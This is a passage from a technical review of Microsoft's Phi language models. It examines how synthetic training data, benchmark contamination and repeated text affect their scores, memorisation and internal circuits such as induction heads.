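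Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse than models trained on web text, while those trained only on rewrites did about as well but learned no faster. Mixtures were better than any synthetic text alone. With one third rewrites and two thirds web text, models given large amounts of data reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. Textbooks helped only in small proportions. For a 1-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 33% textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with 67% stayed behind.

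The 33% textbook mixture looked better with more training data, but its advantage over web text appeared to shrink when the team enlarged the model and kept the data fixed at 50 billion tokens. In a finer search with about 400 further models, the best share of encyclopedia-style rewrites was consistently near 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the best share of rewrites. The researchers write that textbook data often degrades performance even when web text dominates the mixture. Their curves support this for small data budgets, but not for the 33% mixture beyond 20 billion tokens.

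These results only appear to conflict with those for phi-1.5, because the two comparisons measure different things. About 83% of phi-1.5's training tokens were synthetic, and it beat its web-only variant on nearly everything. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts whatever people write, including names, quirks of style and formatting. The team found that some of the highest losses came from tokens, such as a paragraph break, that were common in the test text but rare in a given training set. A model can be poor at predicting the next word of a court opinion and still be good at school mathematics. The team also left code and mathematics collections, the areas where Phi models are strongest, out of the test text, and ran no standard benchmarks.

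The teacher models also differ, and a 7-billion-parameter model probably writes worse textbooks than GPT-3.5 does. The researchers tried Llama 3 teachers of different sizes and found that text from the 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from the 8-billion-parameter one. But they tested this only on rewrites, where the teacher is given a source page. A textbook depends more on what the teacher learned in training. Their study is good evidence that training heavily on generated textbooks makes a model worse at predicting human prose, but it doesn't show how much a better teacher would help.

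### What the profile predicts about internals

Two predictions follow about what researchers should find inside synthetic-heavy models. Both are inferences from test scores.

The first prediction is that synthetic-heavy models store rare facts more weakly. When a web-trained model processes the name of a minor historical figure, its residual stream (the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output) should contain more information about that person than a synthetic-heavy model's does. For famous people the difference should be small. If both models contain the information but only one produces the answer, the problem is retrieval rather than how rarely the fact appeared in training. In studies of transfer, a method for tracing factual recall may appear to fail on a Phi model because the model never learned the fact, so researchers should first select questions that both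 models answer correctly.

The second is stronger procedural circuits, the groups of components that carry out steps such as tracking a variable or passing an intermediate result to the next line. Phi-1.5's lead over its web-only variant in mathematics and code is a reason to expect these circuits to have a larger and more consistent effect on the output in synthetic-heavy models. But phi-1's trouble with wording suggests that its circuits may depend on the tidy format of the exercises. If so, their effect should weaken when a prompt is long, ungrammatical or unusually phrased. And if phi-1.5 owes part of its lead to remembered solutions, its circuits may be no stronger than those of a web-trained model.

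## Whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data

Part of the Phi models' lead in mathematics and code may come from benchmark questions in their training text. Microsoft has never released that text, so outsiders can't search it and have to rely on the developers' own searches and on how the models handle questions written after training ended. The results suggest that the models' ability is real but that some benchmark scores exaggerate it. In the clearest measurement, phi-2 scored about 6 points lower on new school mathematics problems than on the public ones.

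### Four routes from the test to the training text

Suppose a benchmark question is to write a function `second_largest(numbers)` that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. Training could give a model an unfair advantage on this question in four ways.

| Route | What the training text would contain | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The same header, description and solution, perhaps from a web page that reprints the benchmark | A search for shared runs of words |
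| Paraphrase | A function `runner_up(scores)` that finds the best score below the winning one, or the original solution translated into Java | A comparison of meaning or code structure, a strong language model as judge, or new questions |
| Teacher model that knows the test | An exercise the teacher wrote when asked for "a Python task on lists": either `second_largest` under another name, or `third_smallest` laid out exactly as the benchmark would lay it out | For copied content, the same checks as for a paraphrase; for copied style, only new questions in a different format |
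| Topic matching | Thousands of exercises on short list functions, because the developers knew that the benchmark tests them | No comparison of texts; only new questions of a different kind, or the developers' own account of how they chose topics |

Verbatim copies and paraphrases of benchmark questions are contamination in the ordinary sense. Training data that only matches the benchmark's topics is closer to teaching to the exam. The model does learn to write short list functions, but its score is a poor guide to how well it handles other kinds of programming.

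Synthetic data carries its own realistic contamination risk, because the teacher model that generates it may have been trained on benchmark questions. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's finding that a quarter of HumanEval had leaked into GPT-4's training data. A teacher like that could pass on benchmark questions that the student model's developers never collected and wouldn't think to look for.

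### Microsoft's tests on phi-1

The exercises are the most obvious place to look for leaked questions in phi-1's training data, because finetuning on them sharply raised its HumanEval score. Gunasekar and colleagues searched the exercises for overlaps with HumanEval, retrained the model without the closest matches, and tested it on new problems.

Gunasekar and colleagues began with the standard check, which looks for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both HumanEval and the exercises. Four HumanEval questions shared a 13-word run with at least one exercise, but all four were false alarms. In one pair, two different tasks happen to define the frequency of an integer in the same words. This makes verbatim copies in the exercises unlikely, but a paraphrase would easily pass the check, and Gunasekar and colleagues call it too crude to find similar code.

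They therefore measured similarity in two other ways. The first was the distance between embeddings, the kind of vectors phi-1's filter used. Code with a similar purpose, names and layout tends to have nearby vectors. The second was a comparison of abstract syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its names or comments. For example, one exercise asks for the two closest holes on a line, and its solution has the same tree as the solution to a HumanEval question about the two closest numbers in a list, though the two problem descriptions share little.

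The team kept the embedding threshold fixed and varied how closely two trees had to match before it deleted the exercise. The mildest pruning removed 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises, and the harshest removed 354,000, or 40%, including many that only vaguely resemble HumanEval. The table groups HumanEval's 164 questions by whether they have a close match in the original exercises and gives the percentage solved in each group. StarCoder, run with a prompt that improves its performance, solves 41.5% overall.

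| Tree match required | Questions with a match | Original phi-1 (matched / rest) | Retrained phi-1 (matched / rest) | StarCoder (matched / rest) | Retrained phi-1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 | 81.7 / 26.9 | 74.6 / 32.3 | 57.7 / 29.0 | 50.6 |
| 0.90 | 93 | 63.4 / 33.8 | 51.6 / 36.6 | 48.4 / 32.4 | 45.1 |
| 0.85 | 106 | 62.3 / 29.3 | 52.8 / 34.5 | 47.2 / 31.0 | 46.3 |
| 0.80 | 116 | 59.5 / 29.2 | 52.6 / 27.1 | 45.7 / 31.2 | 45.1 |

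Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, doesn't explain phi-1's performance. Their conclusion holds up fairly well for what the model learned from the finetuning exercises. With 40% of the exercises removed, the model kept about three quarters of the improvement from finetuning.

The comparison with StarCoder is less favorable to phi-1. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's lead after heavy pruning as a large margin, but 45.1% against 41.5% is only 74 questions against 68. The original phi-1's advantage also came entirely from questions with close matches in its training exercises. At the 0.95 threshold, it led StarCoder by 24 points on those questions and trailed by 2 on the rest. Leakage doesn't explain all of this pattern, because StarCoder, which never trained on the exercises, also did much better on the matched questions. They presumably ask for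 common functions that any large code collection contains. Still, phi-1's exercises were clearly unusually relevant to the benchmark. Pruning can't show whether anyone intended that, since it removes individual exercises but doesn't change the general choice of topics.

The searches also covered only the finetuning exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues report no such pruning of the pretraining text.

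The last part of the defence is a test on new problems, which doesn't require searching the training text. A separate team, with no access to the exercises or the final model, wrote 50 problems in HumanEval's format and tried to make them unlike anything in real code. One problem is to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares the entries at even positions, drops the small entries and removes duplicates. GPT-4 marked each answer from 0 to 10, so partly correct code earned partial credit.

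On the 50 new problems, phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. That gap is too small to support Gunasekar and colleagues' claim that phi-1's score is significantly higher. Their claim that the ranking matches HumanEval's is also wrong, because the 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 scored higher than StarCoder on HumanEval (45% to 34%) but lower on the new problems (45% to 51%).

The new problems show that phi-1 isn't just reciting memorised answers, since it matched StarCoder, a much larger model, on tasks it is very unlikely to have seen in training. They also suggest that HumanEval overstates phi-1's ability, because its 17-point lead over StarCoder there shrank to one point on the new problems. The new scores are also uncertain, because GPT-4 graded the answers without running tests and may favour the style of GPT-3.5, whose output phi-1 was trained on. And because the new problems share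 HumanEval's format, they can't show how much phi-1 gained from practising that format.

### The critics

Five months after phi-1's release, Yang and colleagues showed that a clean n-gram check does not rule out leaked benchmark questions. They had a language model rephrase benchmark questions until an n-gram search no longer matched them to the originals, then finetuned open models on the rephrased versions. Llama-2-13B rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. CodeLlama-13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, well above GPT-4's 67.0%. This is a worst case, since the models trained directly on rephrased test sets and, for MMLU, went through them 16 times. A few paraphrases scattered through billions of tokens would raise scores much less.

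The team also compared detection methods on 200 pairs of HumanEval prompts, half of them rephrasings and half random, scoring each method on a scale where 1 is perfect. A search for matching runs of 10 words scored 0 on the rephrased questions. Embedding searches scored above 0.9 when the rephrased solution was still in Python, but between 0.44 and 0.77 when it was in C. The team's own method uses an embedding search to pick the nearest candidates and GPT-4 to judge each one. It scored at least 0.97 in every case.

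These results partly support phi-1's developers, who also used embeddings to search the exercises. The exercises are all in Python, where such a search works well. But Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 questions in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, the collection of human-written code that was the main source of phi-1's filtered code. Phi-1's filter favoured code that teaches basic concepts, so it may well have kept many of them. StarCoder isn't a clean comparison either, because a sample of its training data contained rephrased versions of 26 of the questions.

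CodeAlpaca, a small synthetic dataset written by an OpenAI model, contained 21 of the HumanEval questions, so generated text can include test questions without anyone putting them there. Some of the matches may be coincidence, because HumanEval consists of elementary functions and it is hard to tell a leaked question from a common one. For example, one match is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, a task that programming courses set long before HumanEval existed.

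The argument became more public after phi-1.5 was released in September 2023. That month, Rylan Schaeffer posted a satirical paper, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, about a tiny model called phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional") that gets perfect scores because its training data consists of benchmarks. The paper contains no evidence about Microsoft's data. The researcher Susan Zhang argued on social media that phi-1.5 had trained on GSM8K, and pointed to the way it completed questions from the benchmark when she gave it only the beginning.

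Yang and colleagues call this kind of test decoding matching and don't treat it as proof. A model may complete a predictable question that was never in its training data, and a model trained on rephrased questions won't reproduce the originals. The second weakness is important for phi-1.5 because its teacher model could have passed on a benchmark question in different words. Susan Zhang's examples were a good reason to investigate, but they couldn't establish whether phi-1.5 had trained on benchmark questions.

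It is even harder to check whether training topics were chosen to match the benchmarks. Li and colleagues write that good synthetic data requires "strategic topic selection" and a deep understanding of knowledge gaps. If they found those gaps by looking at benchmark results, phi-1.5 would have had extra training on exactly what the benchmarks test, and searching its training text would not reveal this.

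### New problems in the style of GSM8K

One way to measure leakage without access to the training text is to write a new test that matches the original and see whether models score lower on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from any language model.

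The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the team matched them on the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer, and then ran three checks:

- They asked annotators to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five. The annotators succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- They gave other annotators 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. The average was 4.4 for GSM1k and 4.1 for GSM8K.
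- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found almost no difference between the sets.

GSM1k may even be slightly easier, so its difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score.

The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K at almost every size and release. The largest drop for any model was about 8 points, and phi-2's was 6. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Because the Mistral models are not known to be synthetic-heavy, an inflated GSM8K score is not a reliable sign of synthetic training data.

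Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues stress that even the most overfitted models could solve problems they can't have trained on, though less often than their GSM8K scores suggest. Whatever inflated phi-2's GSM8K score accounts for roughly one in ten of its correct answers on that benchmark.

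To find the cause, the team measured the probability each model gave the GSM8K test questions, on the assumption that a model gives a higher probability to text it trained on. Models that gave the questions higher probabilities did tend to have larger gaps between the two tests, but the correlation was only 0.36. The mathematical Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their published training data but showed almost no gap. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral-based model, had one of the largest gaps although it gave the questions relatively low probabilities. Its developers had used synthetic data to train the model that rewarded its reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this data passed on the correct steps for GSM8K even if the questions themselves never appeared.

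They conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. Gunasekar and colleagues kept the best of several versions of phi-1 saved during finetuning, but they don't specify how they judged which was best.

GSM1k can't detect every advantage. If developers train a model on school word problems in general, it will do better on both GSM8K and GSM1k and show no gap. Zhang and colleagues also held GSM1k back at first but promised to publish it by June 2025. Once it is public, a good score from a new model is weaker evidence, because the model may have trained on the questions.

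### Old problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 different ways to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, with the same reasoning steps as the originals.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered tests. Scores dropped more on the altered tests for Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 (and for Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B) than for Llama3-8b and GPT-4o, where the drop was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues report further results for phi-2 that are consistent with these. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference.

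Leaked questions would explain this pattern, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one possible cause. The new numbers could also have made the arithmetic harder, though the team kept them in similar ranges to try to prevent this and checked that the models could still do the sums. The difference between models is better evidence of contamination, since harder arithmetic alone should have affected Llama3-8b as well.

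Mirzadeh and colleagues also highlight the gap between a model's best and worst scores on the altered tests, which was around 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce a gap that large, which weakens it as evidence. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each question, its scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically span about 18 points.

A further test, GSM-NoOp, added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%, and Phi-3 did slightly worse when given examples of other questions with irrelevant remarks.

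Every model the team tested did worse on GSM-NoOp, including o1-preview, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, so the drop doesn't prove leakage. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems that include only the information needed to solve them. This could be especially true of Phi models, whose developers selected and generated tidy, self-contained exercises, but nobody has compared models trained on synthetic data with models trained on web data on this test.

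### Phi-4 and a competition held after its training

For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues improved on the decontamination used for earlier Phi models. They compared the training text with 20 benchmarks, including GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH and MMLU. They classed a document as contaminated if it shared any 13-word run with a test question, unless the run was on a list of common phrases, such as standard sets of multiple-choice options. For the remaining documents, they calculated what proportion of the 7-word runs in the shorter text, whether document or question, also appeared in the other. They classed documents with a high proportion as contaminated and those with a moderate proportion as partly contaminated.

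The filter catches some near copies. In the report's example, the training question says that a 71 kg man replaces a 53 kg man in a rowing crew and asks how many rowers there are. The test question gives the number of rowers and asks for the new man's weight. The filter still matches the two questions because they share 15 seven-word sequences.

Abdin and colleagues concede that decontamination can miss rephrased questions, which leaves some doubt about how far phi-4 generalises. If a benchmark question got through the filter and became a seed for phi-4's synthetic text, rewriting would hide it from any later n-gram search. The team did decontaminate the human-written questions they collected, some of which came from sites where variants of benchmark questions circulate.

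The phi-4 team's stronger evidence comes from the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC 10 and AMC 12). Their 78 distinct questions appeared on or after November 6, when the team had already collected all of phi-4's training data, so none can have leaked as copies, as paraphrases or through the teacher model.

Phi-4 averaged above 89 out of 150 over repeated attempts. It beat the other models of its size and several much larger ones, but scored below QwQ, a larger model that reasons at length before answering. Abdin and colleagues disclose that they had three candidate models, all of which scored above 89, and had seen the scores of the other two before choosing phi-4. They chose it on other grounds and before measuring its own score, so selection can hardly have inflated the result.

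The AMC result makes it very unlikely that phi-4's high score on MATH, which also consists of competition problems, is mainly recall. It doesn't rule out a small inflation of the kind GSM1k measured, because the team didn't test whether phi-4 did better on a matched set of older AMC papers. It also doesn't rule out topic matching, since competition problems follow familiar patterns that a developer can prepare a model for. Nor does it show whether leakage inflated phi-4's scores outside mathematics.

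### What leakage would do to an interpretability study

To find out how phi-2 solves a GSM8K problem, a researcher might use the common method of copying internal activity from one prompt into another to see which parts change the answer. Those parts might carry an intermediate sum from one step to the next if phi-2 is working the problem out, or match the wording to a stored number if it has memorised the answer. In both cases the researcher finds components that produce correct answers on a reasoning benchmark, and could easily mistake a circuit for recall for a "reasoning circuit".

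The GSM1k figures suggest that most of phi-2's correct answers to GSM8K don't depend on leakage, so a large random sample of questions would be fairly safe. The risk is greater in a typical study, which examines a handful of questions that the model answers with high confidence, because the model has probably memorized a larger share of those answers.

As a control, researchers can use templates like those of GSM-Symbolic to change the numbers in a question, keep only the versions that the model still answers correctly, and check whether the same components matter each time. A circuit that calculates should produce the new answer, while one that recalls should produce the old answer or fail.

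Comparisons between a Phi model and a web-trained model need this control even more. If the Phi model has stored more of the benchmark than the other model, the two may use different components for that reason alone. A researcher could then mistake a difference in leakage for an effect of synthetic data.

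## What repeated training text does to memorisation and copying

A model is more likely to memorise a passage, leaked or not, if it is trained on that passage several times. Microsoft trained the early Phi models on repeated passes through a small corpus, so this applies to all their training text. Repetition alone can also change a model's internals. In the best experiment on the subject, it damaged the ability to copy from earlier in the prompt more than general prediction. That experiment used web text and much more concentrated repetition, so severe damage of the same kind is unlikely in phi-1.5, though nobody seems to have checked.

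### How often the Phi models saw each text

The number of passes over a dataset is the number of tokens seen in training divided by the number of unique tokens. Gunasekar et al. and Li et al. report enough information to calculate this for each part of the early Phi training mixtures.

| Model | Part of the mixture | Unique tokens | Tokens seen | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | filtered code and synthetic textbooks | under 7B | 50B | about 8 |
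| phi-1 | exercises (finetuning) | 180M | up to 3.1B | up to 17 |
| phi-1.5 | new synthetic prose | 20B | 120B | 6 |
| phi-1.5 | phi-1's data | 7B | 30B | about 4 |
| phi-1.5-web | new synthetic prose | 20B | 120B | 6 |
| phi-1.5-web | phi-1's code data | 6B to 7B | 60B | 9 to 10 |
| phi-1.5-web | filtered web data | at most 95B | 120B | at least 1.3 |

The figure for the exercises is a maximum. The team saved a version of the model every 1,000 steps, so the one it kept may have been trained on the exercises as few as three times.

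Microsoft's figures for phi-2 imply an average of five to six passes over its training data. Phi-4 made nearly 14 passes over its synthetic text but little more than one over its web pages. According to *CheckMIABench* (2026), Pythia, an openly documented model family often used in interpretability, made about 1.5 passes over its corpus. Cosmo-1B, the open counterpart to phi-1.5, made six.

These counts probably understate the repetition in generated text, because a teacher model tends to repeat itself with small changes. Two exercises that differ only in their variable names count as separate text, but they train the model on the same solution.

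### Passages, facts and solution templates

A model trained on repeated text can store the exact wording, a fact or the outline of a solution. It could store all three from the passage on singular matrices in phi-1's textbooks. A model that has stored the wording will continue the passage word for word from its opening. If it has stored the fact, it can answer that a singular matrix has a determinant of zero, however someone phrases the question. The passage also contains a function that tests whether the determinant is exactly zero, and a model that has stored this function as a template may reuse the exact comparison even when instructed to allow for rounding errors.

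The usual test for memorised wording gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it produces exactly the next 50, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. The tester needs the training document, so outsiders can run the test on Cosmo-1B but not on Phi's synthetic text. A match doesn't always prove memorisation. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites earlier work in which models exactly completed texts they had never seen verbatim. In its own trial with shorter extracts, many of the successful completions came from licences, which circulate widely in near-identical copies.

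Closed-book questions, such as those in TriviaQA, test recall of facts, and their results can differ from those of the wording test. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that verbatim memorisation doesn't necessarily predict what questions can extract from a model. Repetition can't supply a fact that the corpus omits. Microsoft's synthetic-only trial model scored poorly on TriviaQA even after more than 20 passes over its training data.

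**Templates** are the hardest kind of repetition to detect. A search for shared wording finds little, because a template can reappear with every name changed. Changing the numbers in a problem, as GSM-Symbolic does, exposes a memorised answer but not a memorised template, which works with any numbers. Detecting a template requires a problem on which its usual method fails. GSM-NoOp comes closer to this, since a model that uses every number in the question will get the answer wrong.

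### The repeated-data experiment

The main evidence on what repetition does inside a model comes from *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team trained models of about one million to one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the standard set-up, 90% of those tokens were unique and the other 10% were repeats of a small random sample. A sample of 100 million tokens (0.1% of the total) therefore appeared 100 times, and one of 10 million appeared 1,000 times. Other runs varied the repeated share, up to 90%.

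A moderate number of repeats did the most harm, while a few repeats or a very large number did little. An 800-million-parameter model that saw the 0.1% sample 100 times predicted new text only about as well as a model with 340 to 400 million parameters trained without repeated data. The damage peaked roughly when models had almost memorised the sample.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2, while perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. Suppose that memorising the repeated tenth of the data uses up half of the larger model. Its average training loss is then

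0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training therefore rewards memorisation even though the model becomes much worse at everything else. If the sample is tiny, storing it takes little capacity. If it is large and appears only a few times, the model can't store it. This is an informal calculation, and the team did not measure how much capacity memorisation actually used.

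Repeated training data harmed copying far more than general prediction. The team gave each model the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and measured how well it predicted the text. With 3% repeated data at the worst number of passes, several models copied only as well as models with a third of their parameters. The same amount of repetition harmed prediction of ordinary test text by no more than a 1.15-fold reduction in model size would. In two-layer models trained with 50% repeated data, at the worst point, additional copies of the paragraph didn't improve predictions at all.

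The team then looked for the mechanism. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" earlier in a story, an induction head helps the model predict "ley" after the next "Durs". Researchers measure how strongly a head attends to the right token with a *prefix-matching score*. To compute it, they give the model a sequence of random tokens twice, so that it can't use meaning or grammar to predict the next token.

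At 3% repeated data, prefix matching also fell by more than the general loss would suggest. Hernandez and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of this effect, giving an average reduction of 32% in effective model size in their summary but a twofold reduction in the main text. Prefix matching suffered this extra damage only when the repeated share was fairly low, whereas copying suffered it at every share. The evidence that repetition damages induction heads is therefore weaker than the evidence that it damages copying, as the team acknowledges.

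When the word "unDursleyish" appeared in a story, a two-layer model trained without repeated data gave the token "ley" a probability of 68%, while the model trained with repeated data gave it 0.4%. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a head storing fixed word patterns had replaced the induction head. They traced each head's contribution to the output but could not tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it.

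### From concentrated repeats to even passes

The experiment used mostly filtered web text and books, and repeated only a small part of it. In the worst case for the 800-million-parameter model, the repeated sample contained one token for every eight parameters. Phi-1.5's new synthetic prose contains about 15 tokens for every parameter, over 100 times that ratio. A model can't memorise that much text for its size in the way the 800-million-parameter model memorised its repeated sample. Phi-1.5 also had no large body of unrepeated text on which its performance could worsen while it memorised the repeated text.

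Hernandez and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of passes at which models reach half of the peak damage. For a model with N parameters, the lower limit is about 4.2 million × N^−0.56 passes. For a model of phi-1.5's size, that is about 33, far more than the four to six passes phi-1.5 made. The fit is noisy and assumes 100 billion training tokens, which is reasonably close to the 150 billion used for phi-1.5.

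Phi-1's exercises are more worrying. They contain about one token for every seven parameters, almost the same ratio as in the worst case above, and phi-1 may have trained on them as many as 17 times with no other text mixed in. That is still fewer than 33 passes, and finetuning uses smaller updates than pretraining. But if any early Phi model stored its training text or templates in bulk, these exercises are the most likely source.

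For phi-4, the same formula gives a limit of about nine passes, and the model made nearly 14 over its synthetic text. The formula is a poor guide to whether this repetition damaged phi-4, because phi-4 trained on 100 times as many tokens as the models in the experiment and its synthetic text contains about 20 tokens for every parameter.

Microsoft's own trials also suggest that repeating text does no serious harm. Abdin and colleagues compared models that made 4 or 12 passes over the same synthetic text in the second phase of training, with the 4-pass models seeing more fresh web text instead. The 12-pass models scored higher on MMLU at each size, with no sign of overfitting. But a model could improve on MMLU while becoming worse at copying.

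A better check is a task in which phi-4 had to find a key in a long, randomly generated file and return the matching value. It scored 100% with about 8,000 tokens of context and 99% with about 16,000, while Qwen-2.5-14B scored 100% at both lengths. A model whose copying had broken down could not have done this, but the task is too easy for both models to reveal small differences, and phi-4 had gone through an extra stage of training on long documents.

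Phi-1's training also differed in its regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Gunasekar and colleagues used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. They also, in effect, stopped early by choosing a version saved two thirds of the way through pretraining. Both measures could reduce memorisation, but Hernandez and colleagues did not test the effect of either.

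### Extraction tests on Phi

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest extraction study to include a Phi model, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested phi-4 and 13 other models on books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict because it requires an average probability of about 87% for each token.

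Across three random samples of 40,000 passages each, phi-4 had the lowest extraction rate of any model tested, under 0.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest, about 0.6%. Larger models generally memorised more, but phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, memorised about as much as models with 7 to 9 billion.

This result may not be due to synthetic data, because phi-4 had probably never seen most of the passages. Cooper and colleagues included it as a control because Microsoft's description of its training data suggested that it had not trained on whole copyrighted books. They call it an imperfect control, since Microsoft did not list the books it used. Phi-4's chat finetuning could also have made it less likely to continue a book word for word.

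Phi-4 did reproduce a few passages. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the matches clustered in four places, which included a quotation from the King James Bible and another from a speech by Barack Obama. Even with up to 800 tokens of context, the model produced none of Coates's own text. Phi-4 can evidently memorise human writing verbatim when it appears in enough places. The study doesn't test whether phi-4 memorised its synthetic textbooks, which it saw far more often than its web pages.

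*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks, argues that text seen fewer than four times in training poses little risk of verbatim reproduction, and that exact extraction usually takes substantial repetition. Nearly all the training text of phi-1 and phi-1.5 was seen at least four times, which suggests that their corpora are worth testing, although this repetition doesn't mean that the models memorised the text.

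Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular document was in the training data, is a possible alternative to extraction. *CheckMIABench* tested existing methods on Pythia and OLMo, another family with open training data, and found they had limited success. Its main test used a version of Pythia saved before the end of the model's first pass through the training data, so the results may underestimate how well the methods would work on text a model has seen six times.

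*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* also cites evidence that synthetic text can reveal whether a document was in the data used to produce it. The paper's own experiments are on finetuned models, and no published extraction or membership study appears to isolate the effect of pretraining on synthetic text. Cosmo-1B would be a good subject for such a study, because its synthetic corpus is public and it made as many passes over that corpus as phi-1.5 made over its own new synthetic text.

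### Whether Phi's induction heads are weaker

If repetition damaged copying in Phi, its induction heads should be weaker than those of web-trained models of equal size. No paper appears to report a prefix-matching score for any Phi model, though someone may have measured it informally. The measurement requires only the model's weights and random tokens, so researchers could compare phi-1.5 with a similarly sized Pythia model. Base models would be better for this comparison because Hernandez and colleagues found that finetuning on fresh text repaired much of the damage.

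A model can copy well with few induction heads, so counting them would not be enough to measure copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head with a score above 0.3 as an induction head and compares ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models with models that have a separate copying component. On a short test, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads. The models with the copying component had only 4 but copied better, though their architecture is unusual.

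A high induction score can also be misleading. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into the natural training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. This made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt. When they disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, performance fell most in the models trained only on natural text, so the extra induction activity in the other models seemed partly redundant.

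A study of Phi should therefore measure the scores, then disable the highest-scoring heads and compare the effect with that of disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) did this with the top 1% and 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

Even if phi-1.5 is clearly weak at copying, the cause might be too few training updates, which is a simpler explanation than repetition. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), three models learned to copy reliably after about 38,000 updates, regardless of how many tokens they had seen. Phi-1.5's stated batch size implies about 36,000 updates, and the base version of phi-1 had 24,000. The threshold may differ for other models, but a model with too few updates could have weak induction heads even if it never saw the same text twice.

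## What a comparison must hold fixed to isolate the effect of synthetic data

If phi-1.5's induction heads were weaker than Pythia's, the cause could be repeated text or too few training updates, both of which can also occur with human-written data. Nearly every comparison between a Phi model and a web-trained model has this problem, because the models differ in much more than who wrote their training data.

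In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than a researcher change one factor and leave the rest much the same. In the 1850s, two companies supplied the same London streets with water from different parts of the Thames, so the physician John Snow could compare cholera deaths among neighbours who differed in little but their water. Comparing Phi with Pythia or GPT-2 is a weak natural experiment on synthetic data, because Microsoft changed many other things as well. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, note that the effect of data is hard to assess from off-the-shelf models, which vary in data, optimiser and modelling choices all at once.

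Each of these other differences is a confound, meaning it could by itself produce a result that a researcher would attribute to synthetic data. The table compares phi-1.5 with the two web-trained models closest to it in size. The Pythia figures come from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023).

| | phi-1.5 | Pythia-1.4B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,600 |
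| Attention heads per layer | 32 | 16 | 25 |
| Attention and neurons in a layer | in parallel | in parallel | one after the other |
| Tokeniser | CodeGen's, an extension of GPT-2's | trained on Pythia's own corpus | GPT-2's |
| Tokens seen | 150B | 300B | undisclosed |
| Training updates | about 36,000 | 143,000 | undisclosed |

### Architecture and tokeniser

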